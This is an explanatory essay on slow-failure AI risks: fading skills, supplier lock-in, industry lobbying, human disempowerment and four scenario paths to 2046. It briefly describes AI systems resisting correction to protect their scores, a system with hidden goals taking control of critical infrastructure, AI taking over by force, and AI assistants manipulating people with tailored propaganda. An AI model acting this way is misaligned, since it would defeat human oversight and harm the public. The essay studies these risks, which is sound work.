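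AI can also help judges. A court in Stuttgart had more than 10,000 diesel-emissions cases waiting, many nearly identical, when it began using an assistant called OLGA to sort them and find suitable passages from earlier rulings. IBM, which built OLGA, says it cut processing time by more than half. Judges still decide the cases, but ready-made passages could lead to hollow review if judges stop reading the files.

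*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at the 2025 ICLR conference in which an AI system gave reviewers private feedback on vague or mistaken comments. About 27% of those who got this feedback revised their reviews, and independent readers preferred the revised versions. The feedback led these reviewers to judge more carefully while still making the judgments themselves.

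In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a language model as a mediator in political discussions. Small groups in Britain wrote down their views on divisive questions, and the model drafted a statement for each group to criticise and improve. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterward. The Google DeepMind experiment doesn't show whether the method would work when participants have real power at stake and a reason to manipulate the result.

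### Surveillance and accountability

AI can also weaken accountability by making a government more capable. Hartzog and Silbey cite the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting team that used AI in 2025 to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had kept separate to protect people's privacy and legal rights. Officials who expect to be watched are less likely to report wrongdoing.

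Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases made later protests less likely. Protest is one way a government learns that its policies are hurting people, so a state that prevents it may keep order but fail to notice the harm.

### Three series to follow

Backlogs are the easiest of these problems to track. The US federal courts publish the number of pending cases and, twice a year, list the motions that judges have left undecided for more than six months. State courts matter more because they hear most cases, but their figures are harder to compare.

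The best measure of hollowing out would be the share of decisions for which a person has given individual reasons, but no government seems to publish it. An auditor could estimate this share to within about five percentage points by drawing 400 decisions at random and checking whether each responds to the facts and arguments of the case. Software can write reasons that sound individual, so the auditor would also need to know how long an official had each file open and how often officials changed the software's draft. Planting a few known errors in the drafts each year would show whether officials were reading them.

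The rate at which higher courts overturn a court's rulings helps show whether its faster decisions are also worse. If that rate rises while the court's backlog shrinks, its judgement has probably worsened as it sped up. As with refused medical claims, the reversal rate has to be interpreted alongside the number of appeals. It also leaves out cases that a government loses and does not appeal, as Australia's did for years with Robodebt, so courts should count those cases too.

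## Why the damage may be hard to reverse

A court or regulator that finds an AI system harmful still has to get people to stop using it. If this always happened within a few years, most of the harms described so far would follow the correction path. The slow-failure scenarios therefore depend on lock-in, which makes a system hard to stop using even after it is found harmful.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

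Christiano's first story doesn't fully explain why people wouldn't take back control from systems that pursue bad proxies. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) proposed five mechanisms that could explain this.

Competition is the most familiar obstacle to reversing the damage. A police chief may know that a prediction program is unfair and keep it anyway, because dropping it could raise his department's recorded crime and damage his career. Everyone might be better off if all departments dropped these programs, but a department that does so alone falls behind the others.

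Regulatory capture occurs when people who profit from a system use lobbying or donations to weaken the rules. Clarke gives the example of five oil companies that spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 onward.

It can also be unclear whether the system does harm. Its defenders can point to rising figures, because the system exists to raise them, while critics may have only a vague sense that life is getting worse. Harm is even harder to show when records make the system's errors look correct.

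The damage may be hard to reverse once a society depends on AI and has lost the skills to work without it. Clarke compares AI to electricity. If researchers showed that electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid but would hardly switch it off. And if AI systems replaced most doctors, medical schools would close, and nobody could take over again.

Finally, the systems may resist correction, because correction would lower their scores. For example, a policing system rewarded for low numbers of complaints might better protect people who don't complain. Clarke expects systems with narrow, short tasks to resist only in small ways like this, and more general systems to resist much more.

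His closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools, and a tribe without guns risked destruction by its neighbours. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. No single sale had seemed decisive, but by 1872, after broken agreements, confiscations and war, the British had much of the power over the country's future.

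Clarke called his precedents "far from decisive evidence", and he chose them because lock-in had occurred. He recommended looking for cases in which the same mechanisms did not produce lock-in. Leaded petrol is one example. In a comment on his post, Rohin Shah agreed that lock-in was a danger but attributed most of the danger to dependency and opposition.

### Skills that fade

People can go back to the old way of working only if somebody can still do it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

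*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept doing some examinations unaided. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

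At the same time, however, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. One would expect this if the new patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had lost skill and AI only partly made up for it.

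A review of AI and doctors' reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find such a loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% afterward, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did better with AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%) but kept no clear benefit after they stopped using it. The trial was too small to rule out a real loss, because the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%.

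Both results could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether when Pedersen and colleagues tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. If so, a hospital that plans to withdraw a system can give its doctors time to recover their skills, but it would not have that time if its supplier failed overnight.

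People can't recover a skill they never learned. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI assistants for maths practice with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam where AI wasn't allowed. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice results even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

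Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar among programmers, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

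Some evidence points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors. Overall, the harm seems to depend on whether learners still have to think for themselves, which teachers and employers can influence.

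The effect on a profession builds up slowly. If careers last 40 years and everyone who joins from 2026 onward learns only with AI, half the profession in 2046 will never have worked without it. Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls well but often struggled to keep track of where they were without the computer's map. Regular practice is the obvious remedy, but it costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

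### The cost of leaving a supplier

An organisation with skilled staff may still be unable to leave its AI supplier. Many organisations buy AI from cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, concluded that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. Some customers no doubt stay because they are content, but the regulator also blamed technical obstacles and fees for moving data.

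A programmer can often switch to another company's AI model by changing a few lines of code. Even so, only 11% of the businesses that Menlo Ventures surveyed for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.) It is harder to move records stored in the supplier's format, instructions that staff have tailored to one model, and procedures designed around its answers.

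Suppliers can also cut off their customers. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf stayed in business because it could offer other models and buy some access to Claude elsewhere. If the same thing happened to a benefits office with one AI supplier and no caseworkers, the office would have to stop paying people.

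The later a system's harm is discovered, the more people depend on the system. Suppose a system does £2 million of harm a year, and an office will replace it only if the change pays for itself within five years, so replacement can cost at most £10 million. Replacement costs £3 million in the first year of use and £3 million more with each further year, as the office builds its work around the system. The office would still switch in the third year, at £9 million, but not in the fourth, at £12 million. If it takes six months of testing and three years of research to establish the harm, the office won't have proof until the fourth year, when replacement is already too expensive.

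Laws can make it easier to switch suppliers. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to leave on two months' notice, and it bans switching fees from January 2027. EU rules also require banks to have exit plans for their most important technology suppliers. These rules help customers move their data, but they don't bring back staff who know how to do the work.

### Who pays to keep it

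People who gain from an arrangement usually know it and have money to defend it. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 US elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into its own funds for state races.

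Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a fund that cryptocurrency companies set up. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. But other politicians could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry, and in July 2025 Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted.

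The AI industry is divided over regulation, and spending against it has so far delayed and weakened rules more reliably than it has prevented them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. The act sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models, and New York's governor signed a weaker version of it a month later.

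### When institutions no longer need people

Clarke's mechanisms explain why a particular system may stay in place. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose the power to change much of anything. As noted earlier, they start from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People can also apply deliberate pressure by voting, striking and boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less.

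People can pay for what they want because somebody needs their work, and other people earn a living by supplying it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Total output could keep growing, with more of it going to data centres and other things AI systems need.

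Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They present a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising pay in the 2030s would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

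Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, select and pass on material without any followers, which removes that limit. Culture could also change too fast for people to learn which new ideas and habits are bad for them.

States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Governments have invested in schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police might need its citizens even less.

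Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy part of society tries to rescue another, it can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI eliminates most wages, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens now depend on the state for their livelihood, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People who have lost their economic power are therefore less able to protect their influence over politics and culture.

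The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway became a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote, so formal rights can evidently preserve people's influence after they stop being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway had strong courts and a free press when the oil money arrived. These examples are less reassuring if AI weakens such institutions before people lose their economic usefulness.

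Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent therefore has to explain how voting, replacing the system and reforming the institutions would all fail.

### What the labour figures show

If workers are losing leverage, their share of income should fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. AI may continue this decline, but most of the fall since 2000 happened before chatbots existed, and economists have blamed it on trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, among other causes.

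An effect on employment may appear sooner among young workers, because companies can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used the payroll records of millions of Americans and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to employment in less exposed jobs between late 2022 and mid-2025, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of older workers in the same jobs showed no such fall.

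The cause is in dispute. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The adjustment for company-wide changes accounts for only part of this, because a company short of money may cut its junior programmers first. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed jobs to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries also reported no change in employment.

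So far, the data show at most a problem for beginners in certain jobs, which is much narrower than workers losing leverage across the economy. It could still contribute to lock-in, because beginners who aren't hired as accountants in 2026 won't have the experience to check the software in 2046.

### Where is the resistance?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people are strangely passive in these scenarios. He says that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out responses that could counteract it, such as protest, regulation and open conflict.

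Disruptive technology has often met organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička notes that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but he thinks workers displaced by AI may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. People may also resist a system that seems to limit their freedom, even if it helps them. He expects Europe, China and the United States to take different courses because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

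Jedlička also expects resistance to begin before the most powerful systems exist. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the expectation of such systems causes enough upheaval to redirect AI development. If enough people act on a warning that AI will make people powerless, they could help prevent that outcome.

Jedlička overstates his case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and revolution. They argue that a state with AI surveillance could predict unrest and stop it early, and the research on Chinese cities described earlier gives this some support. Jedlička knows the passage but considers it marginal. They mainly disagree about whether resistance will be strong enough.

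A small difference in how strongly society corrects a harm could decide whether the harm shrinks or grows. Suppose a harm grows by 10% each year, and protest and regulation then remove 15% of it. After 15 years, it has shrunk by almost two-thirds. If surveillance or lobbying halves the annual correction to 7.5%, the harm is instead about 30% larger after 15 years.

Jedlička concedes that past societies may have corrected themselves only by luck, and that conflict can strengthen the people already in power. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. Although his criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, it gives little reason to expect a good outcome.

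### Harms that people reversed

Leaded petrol is a hard test of the idea of lock-in, because at least four of Clarke's mechanisms were present. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and within two years workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. For decades the industry paid for much of the research on the fuel's safety, which kept the evidence ambiguous. Engines came to depend on leaded petrol, and no refiner wanted to be the only one to give it up.

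The US government nevertheless began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, as Pirkle, Brody and colleagues reported in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Leaded petrol could be phased out because a blood test measured the harm directly, unleaded petrol did the same job, and the powerful car industry had a reason to support the change. Lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers had started fitting to meet pollution rules. Even with these advantages, the United States took more than 70 years to go from first sale to final ban. Slow harms from AI often lack such a test, and a bank or benefits office may have no substitute ready for the AI system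 it uses.

A reversal can also be fast. When exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator set school-leavers' grades with an algorithm that lowered 39% of the grades their teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government withdrew the algorithm's grades four days after publishing them. It could do so because the teachers' grades already existed. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts after a union challenged its claim that an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The bank still had the staff, but after five years without them it would have had to hire and train a new team.

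Coordination can undo even an expensive lock-in. Jedlička uses track width as an example of a choice that becomes hard to undo, since a railway company that changes alone cuts itself off from its neighbours. But railways across the American South agreed to change together, and over two days in 1886 they moved one rail of about 11,500 miles of track three inches inward.

Jedlička lists hunger strikes, union action and attempts to sabotage training data among existing protests against AI, but judges them too small to stop its spread. Some protests have succeeded on narrower issues. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of US data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

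These campaigns had a visible target, such as a building site or a lost job. People don't protest against a slow decline in doctors' skills or in the attention clerks pay to the decisions they sign. Resistance therefore seems likely to correct some AI harms well before 2046, but to do least about those that gradually make people unable to manage without AI.

### Withdrawals, switching times and days without AI

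The most direct evidence against lock-in would be a record of organisations successfully withdrawing or fixing harmful systems. For each system, researchers could note when someone first published evidence of the harm and when the organisation fixed the system or stopped using it. They would also have to include failed attempts, since successes alone would look encouraging even if they were rare. If the typical delay between the two dates grew from months to years, dependence would probably be increasing.

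Switching times are harder to find because organisations seldom publish them. Regulators could ask banks and public offices to move one service to another supplier or to human staff every few years and report how long it took. This would be much stronger evidence that they can switch than a written exit plan. The share of customers who switch each year is also useful, but a low share can mean that customers are either trapped or satisfied.

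Organisations need to measure deliberately how well their staff work without AI, because they can't observe this if the software is always on. The Polish centres could detect a change only because the software was off on certain days for a research trial. Other hospitals could schedule such days permanently, and tax offices or software companies could have staff do a sample of their work without AI. The samples would need to be fairly large. A group of hospitals would need about 800 examinations without AI in each period it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in the share of patients with an adenoma found.

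## Four paths from 2026 to 2046 and the odds experts give

How well a country copes with harmful AI systems depends largely on whether people can still withdraw or change them. People can still do this on the correction and chronic-harm paths, but not on the loss-of-influence path. On the breakdown path, the systems they relied on have stopped working.

### Three questions that separate the paths

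Three yes-or-no questions, taken in order, put a country on exactly one path at any given date:

1. Have at least three essential services, such as electricity, payments and hospitals, failed together after a shock and stayed largely out of use for a year? If so, the country is on the breakdown path.
2. If not, would most essential services need more than five years to remove or replace an AI system that the people in charge agreed was harmful? If so, it is on the loss-of-influence path.
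3. If not, have people ended more harm from AI over the past five years than has newly arisen? If so, the country is on the correction path. Otherwise it is on the chronic-harm path.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but people who fix them in advance can't adjust them later to get the answer they prefer. A country can change paths. If it became unable to replace its systems in 2034 and those systems collapsed in 2036, it would move from loss of influence to breakdown once the services had been down for a year.

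The third question is the hardest to answer, because some harms are discovered late. Dutch tax officials were already wrongly pursuing parents in 2010, but an outsider assessing the country that year would probably have missed it. In 2026 most rich countries are probably on the chronic-harm path. They can still withdraw a bad system, but slow harms seem to be arising faster than anyone reduces them.

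One way to compare the paths is to follow a bookkeeper who is 30 in 2026. She will probably use AI much more by 2031, whichever path her country takes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours, about 4 times the level at the time of the forecast, and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults, about 2.5 times the level then.

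### Correction

On the correction path, the first harms to shrink by 2031 are those with a clear victim and a clear decision. When a bank's program refuses the bookkeeper a loan, the letter gives the reason, and an employee who can overrule the program reviews her case within two weeks. She also reads about more AI scandals than she did in 2026 because auditors and journalists can now see the records, so anyone judging by the headlines could mistake this path for a worse one.

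Slower harms begin to shrink by 2036. Hospitals and tax offices do some of their work without AI so that staff keep their skills, and a few platforms rank political posts by what users say they want to see. The checks cost money, so the bookkeeper pays a little more for some services. By 2046 people have dealt with most of the problems of 2036, though new systems still cause new ones.

Success on this path could weaken support for its safeguards. After ten quiet years, auditors and manual practice may look as wasteful as large cash reserves did to banks before the financial crisis. A government short of money could cut both, and the country would drift back toward chronic harm.

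### Chronic harm

In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader named Zvi asked whether the first story described a future catastrophe or current events. He thought existing systems were already making it much harder for people to pursue anything they couldn't measure quickly. The chronic-harm path largely continues what he described, mainly through proxies that make money for their owners and automated errors that repeat.

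In 2031 the bookkeeper sees a program wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits. Newspapers expose the error, a minister apologises, and the office buys a similar program from another company. In 2036 a program stops her own child benefit, and she gets it back on appeal eighteen months later. By 2046 she ignores videos unless she trusts the person who sent them. People have much the same complaints as in 2026, but about more systems.

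A harm that affects few people in any one year can still affect many over a generation. If 2% of people suffer a serious wrongful decision each year, and everyone faces the same risk, about a third of the population will have suffered at least one after twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰).

A country could move from chronic harm to correction if it had the conditions that helped end leaded petrol, such as a direct measurement of the harm, a ready substitute and an industry that gained from the change. It may move to loss of influence simply as time passes. The bookkeeper learned her job before AI could do it, and she will be 50 in 2046. If nobody trains her successors to work without AI, the country could lose the ability to replace its AI systems as her generation retires, without anyone deciding that it should.

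### Loss of influence

For its first few years, this path may be more pleasant than chronic harm. In 2031 the bookkeeper's benefit claims take minutes, and her firm's software closes the monthly accounts overnight. The firm stops hiring trainees, and the benefits office closes its counters. This path leads to harm mainly through fading skills and dependence on a few suppliers, which do little visible damage while the software works.

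In 2036 a party wins an election after promising to replace the program that decides benefit claims. The new minister learns that restoring the old service would take most of a decade. Lobbyists warn that payments could stop for months, so the government drops the plan. By 2046 the bookkeeper can still vote, complain and appeal, but another program answers her complaints, and no election changes how employers, doctors or officials treat her. She may still have a good income, which is compatible with the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

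A country may be on this path for years without anyone noticing, because people find out only when they try to change something.

A society could still leave this path, though it would take more than five years. A government could spend ten years training new caseworkers, perhaps with AI as a teacher. But voters would have to want this enough to pay for it, and people who live well may not. A long outage could change their minds, or it could cause a breakdown if the systems were fragile enough.

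### Breakdown and the perfect storm of 2040

The years before a breakdown look like one of the other paths. In 2031 card payments fail for an afternoon. In 2036 they fail for three days, and the bookkeeper's hospital postpones operations. Service returns to normal each time, which reassures her, but each recovery takes the staff longer.

Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", describes how a world of this kind could collapse in 2040. The letters stand for five groups of harm:

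- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person responds. Each success makes the next one easier, until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- Insecurity threats: Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators and combine them into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell a relative's message from an imitation.
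- Surveillance and erosion of trust: Democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people start to censor themselves.
- Economic destabilisation: Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into a US-led and a Chinese-led bloc, while trading programs react to one another and make markets unstable.
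- Rights infringement: Constant data collection removes people's privacy, and programs single some of them out for suspicion without good reason.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets collapse and riots break out. Governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have made people suspicious of one another. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

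Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other, to divide such a collapse into four stages. It starts with a perturbation, a local disturbance such as a software fault. The effects then spread to connected systems. Next they compound, as failures overload other parts or feed back and grow. Finally, the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

A smaller, invented case has the same stages. A faulty update makes one bank's fraud-detection program block genuine payments. Other banks rely on its warnings, so they block the same customers. Worried customers withdraw cash, and the programs count the withdrawals as further signs of fraud. Eventually so many cards fail that shops stop accepting them, and the payment system no longer works for anyone.

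Suppose each failed service brings down another 0.5 services on average. One failure then leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2 failures, counting the first. At 0.8 the total is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. At the threshold of 1 or above, a cascade can continue until no services are left to fail. A country could move from 0.5 to 0.9 over fifteen years with little warning in its everyday record, because many faults would still cause no further failures.

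The 2040 story doesn't test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis very well. She claims that a modest disturbance could destroy a weakened society, but a blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. To show that the earlier harms mattered, she would have to compare the effects of the same attack on both. The story also doesn't establish that the collapse would be permanent. Richard Ngo raised a similar objection in the comments about the cascade in Christiano's second story. He noted that the story didn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones, and asked whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure to make the damage permanent.

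A country can reduce the danger before any shock by keeping spare capacity, varied suppliers and staff who can work by hand, so that one failure brings down fewer services. If the country still breaks down in 2040, the bookkeeper may have electricity on most days by 2046 but no reliable way to prove what she earned or owned before. As they rebuild, people could insist on manual backups and start correcting old harms, or an emergency government could hand even more authority to whatever AI systems still work.

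### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds, each with an outlook to 2040. It scores them from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, four of which appear below. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A high security score means that systems mostly act as intended and misuse does limited damage. The last column applies the three questions above and is not part of the government's work.

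| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Closest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Chronic harm |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Chronic harm |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Correction |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Loss of influence |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Loss of influence |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy end up on different paths even though AI is equally capable in both, so capability alone doesn't determine the path. In Augmented Growth, law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, people retain final approval of major decisions but overrule AI less and less. They lose influence without a failure of alignment, since the AI systems mostly do what their operators intend.

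Open Frontier is the closest of the five to breakdown. Companies, governments and attackers all use cheap AI models that anyone can download and modify, and defences generally fall behind. Runaway systems have already caused service outages. In Take-Off, a system with hidden goals has gained control of critical systems. People can't withdraw it, so this world falls on the loss-of-influence path under the second question, although it gets there suddenly, which the slow-failure scenarios exclude.

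The Government Office for Science presents the scenarios as a way to test policies, not as predictions, and gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out any intervention by the UK government, which makes sense for testing new policies but means the scenarios show little about how problems would be corrected. Augmented Growth comes closest to showing this, because dangerous accidents have led to better safety methods and shared standards among allies. Even in that scenario, many workers can't do their jobs when AI fails, and according to the outlook to 2040, the reasons for keeping people involved may not last.

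### How long the slow phase could last

All four paths assume that AI improves slowly enough for years of gradual change to matter. Christiano conceded that his slow phase could be brief, but explained that it was the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster. He wrote that if humanity had built a vast structure around the sun by 2050, it wasn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048. He guessed that it might take about a year before AI systems took over by force, but he also expected that people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

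Carl Shulman thought halfway states were unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to repair existing harms. He allowed that one kind of mixed outcome could last, in which AI systems took over some countries, such as the United States and China, while Japan's systems stayed under human control.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. The plan could work if people could check the proposed solutions, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place.

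Shulman also assumes that people with a tool for repairing a harm will use it. A company that profits from an addictive feed already knows how to make it less addictive. Since he wrote in 2019, chatbots have become far better at following instructions, but X's ranking still favoured toxic and polarising posts in late 2024. This suggests that repair requires a law, a court order or a commercial reason as well as better technology, and all of these can take years. It doesn't refute Shulman, because he had much more powerful AI in mind.

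If AI improves slowly, testers and rule-makers have a better chance of catching up, which makes correction more likely. But slow progress may also make the problem seem less urgent. Chronic harm could then continue for decades, because people would have neither powerful new tools to repair it nor a dramatic failure to force a decision. Loss of influence would still be possible, but mainly through retirements and office closures rather than sudden mass replacement of workers.

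Fast growth would probably keep the period of chronic harm short, as Shulman expected. Correction would depend on AI systems doing much of the testing, because the world would change greatly during the five years a rule might take to write. Employers could replace so many people within a few years that a country would lose influence before anyone established the harm. Breakdown would also become more likely if organisations connected new systems before learning how they fail together, although better AI defences could stop some of the attacks that might trigger it.

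### What the forecasting panel expects

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It also questioned superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

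Experts and superforecasters both gave such an event, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall probability of about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. Both results are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the individual forecasts. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. Either could plausibly trigger a breakdown, but an event that killed 50 people would be far too small to count as one.

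The panel's question about democracy is closer to loss of influence, because citizens who can't remove their government will struggle to make it withdraw an AI system. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then.

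The 25% applies only if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. For someone who thinks this has a one-in-five chance, the rapid case adds 5 percentage points to the overall probability. A country could also become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI.

The panel also expected faster progress to make extreme outcomes more likely. The median expert gave a 1% chance if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid, that by 2050 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. A breakdown could ruin a country while killing far fewer people, so its probability may be much higher.

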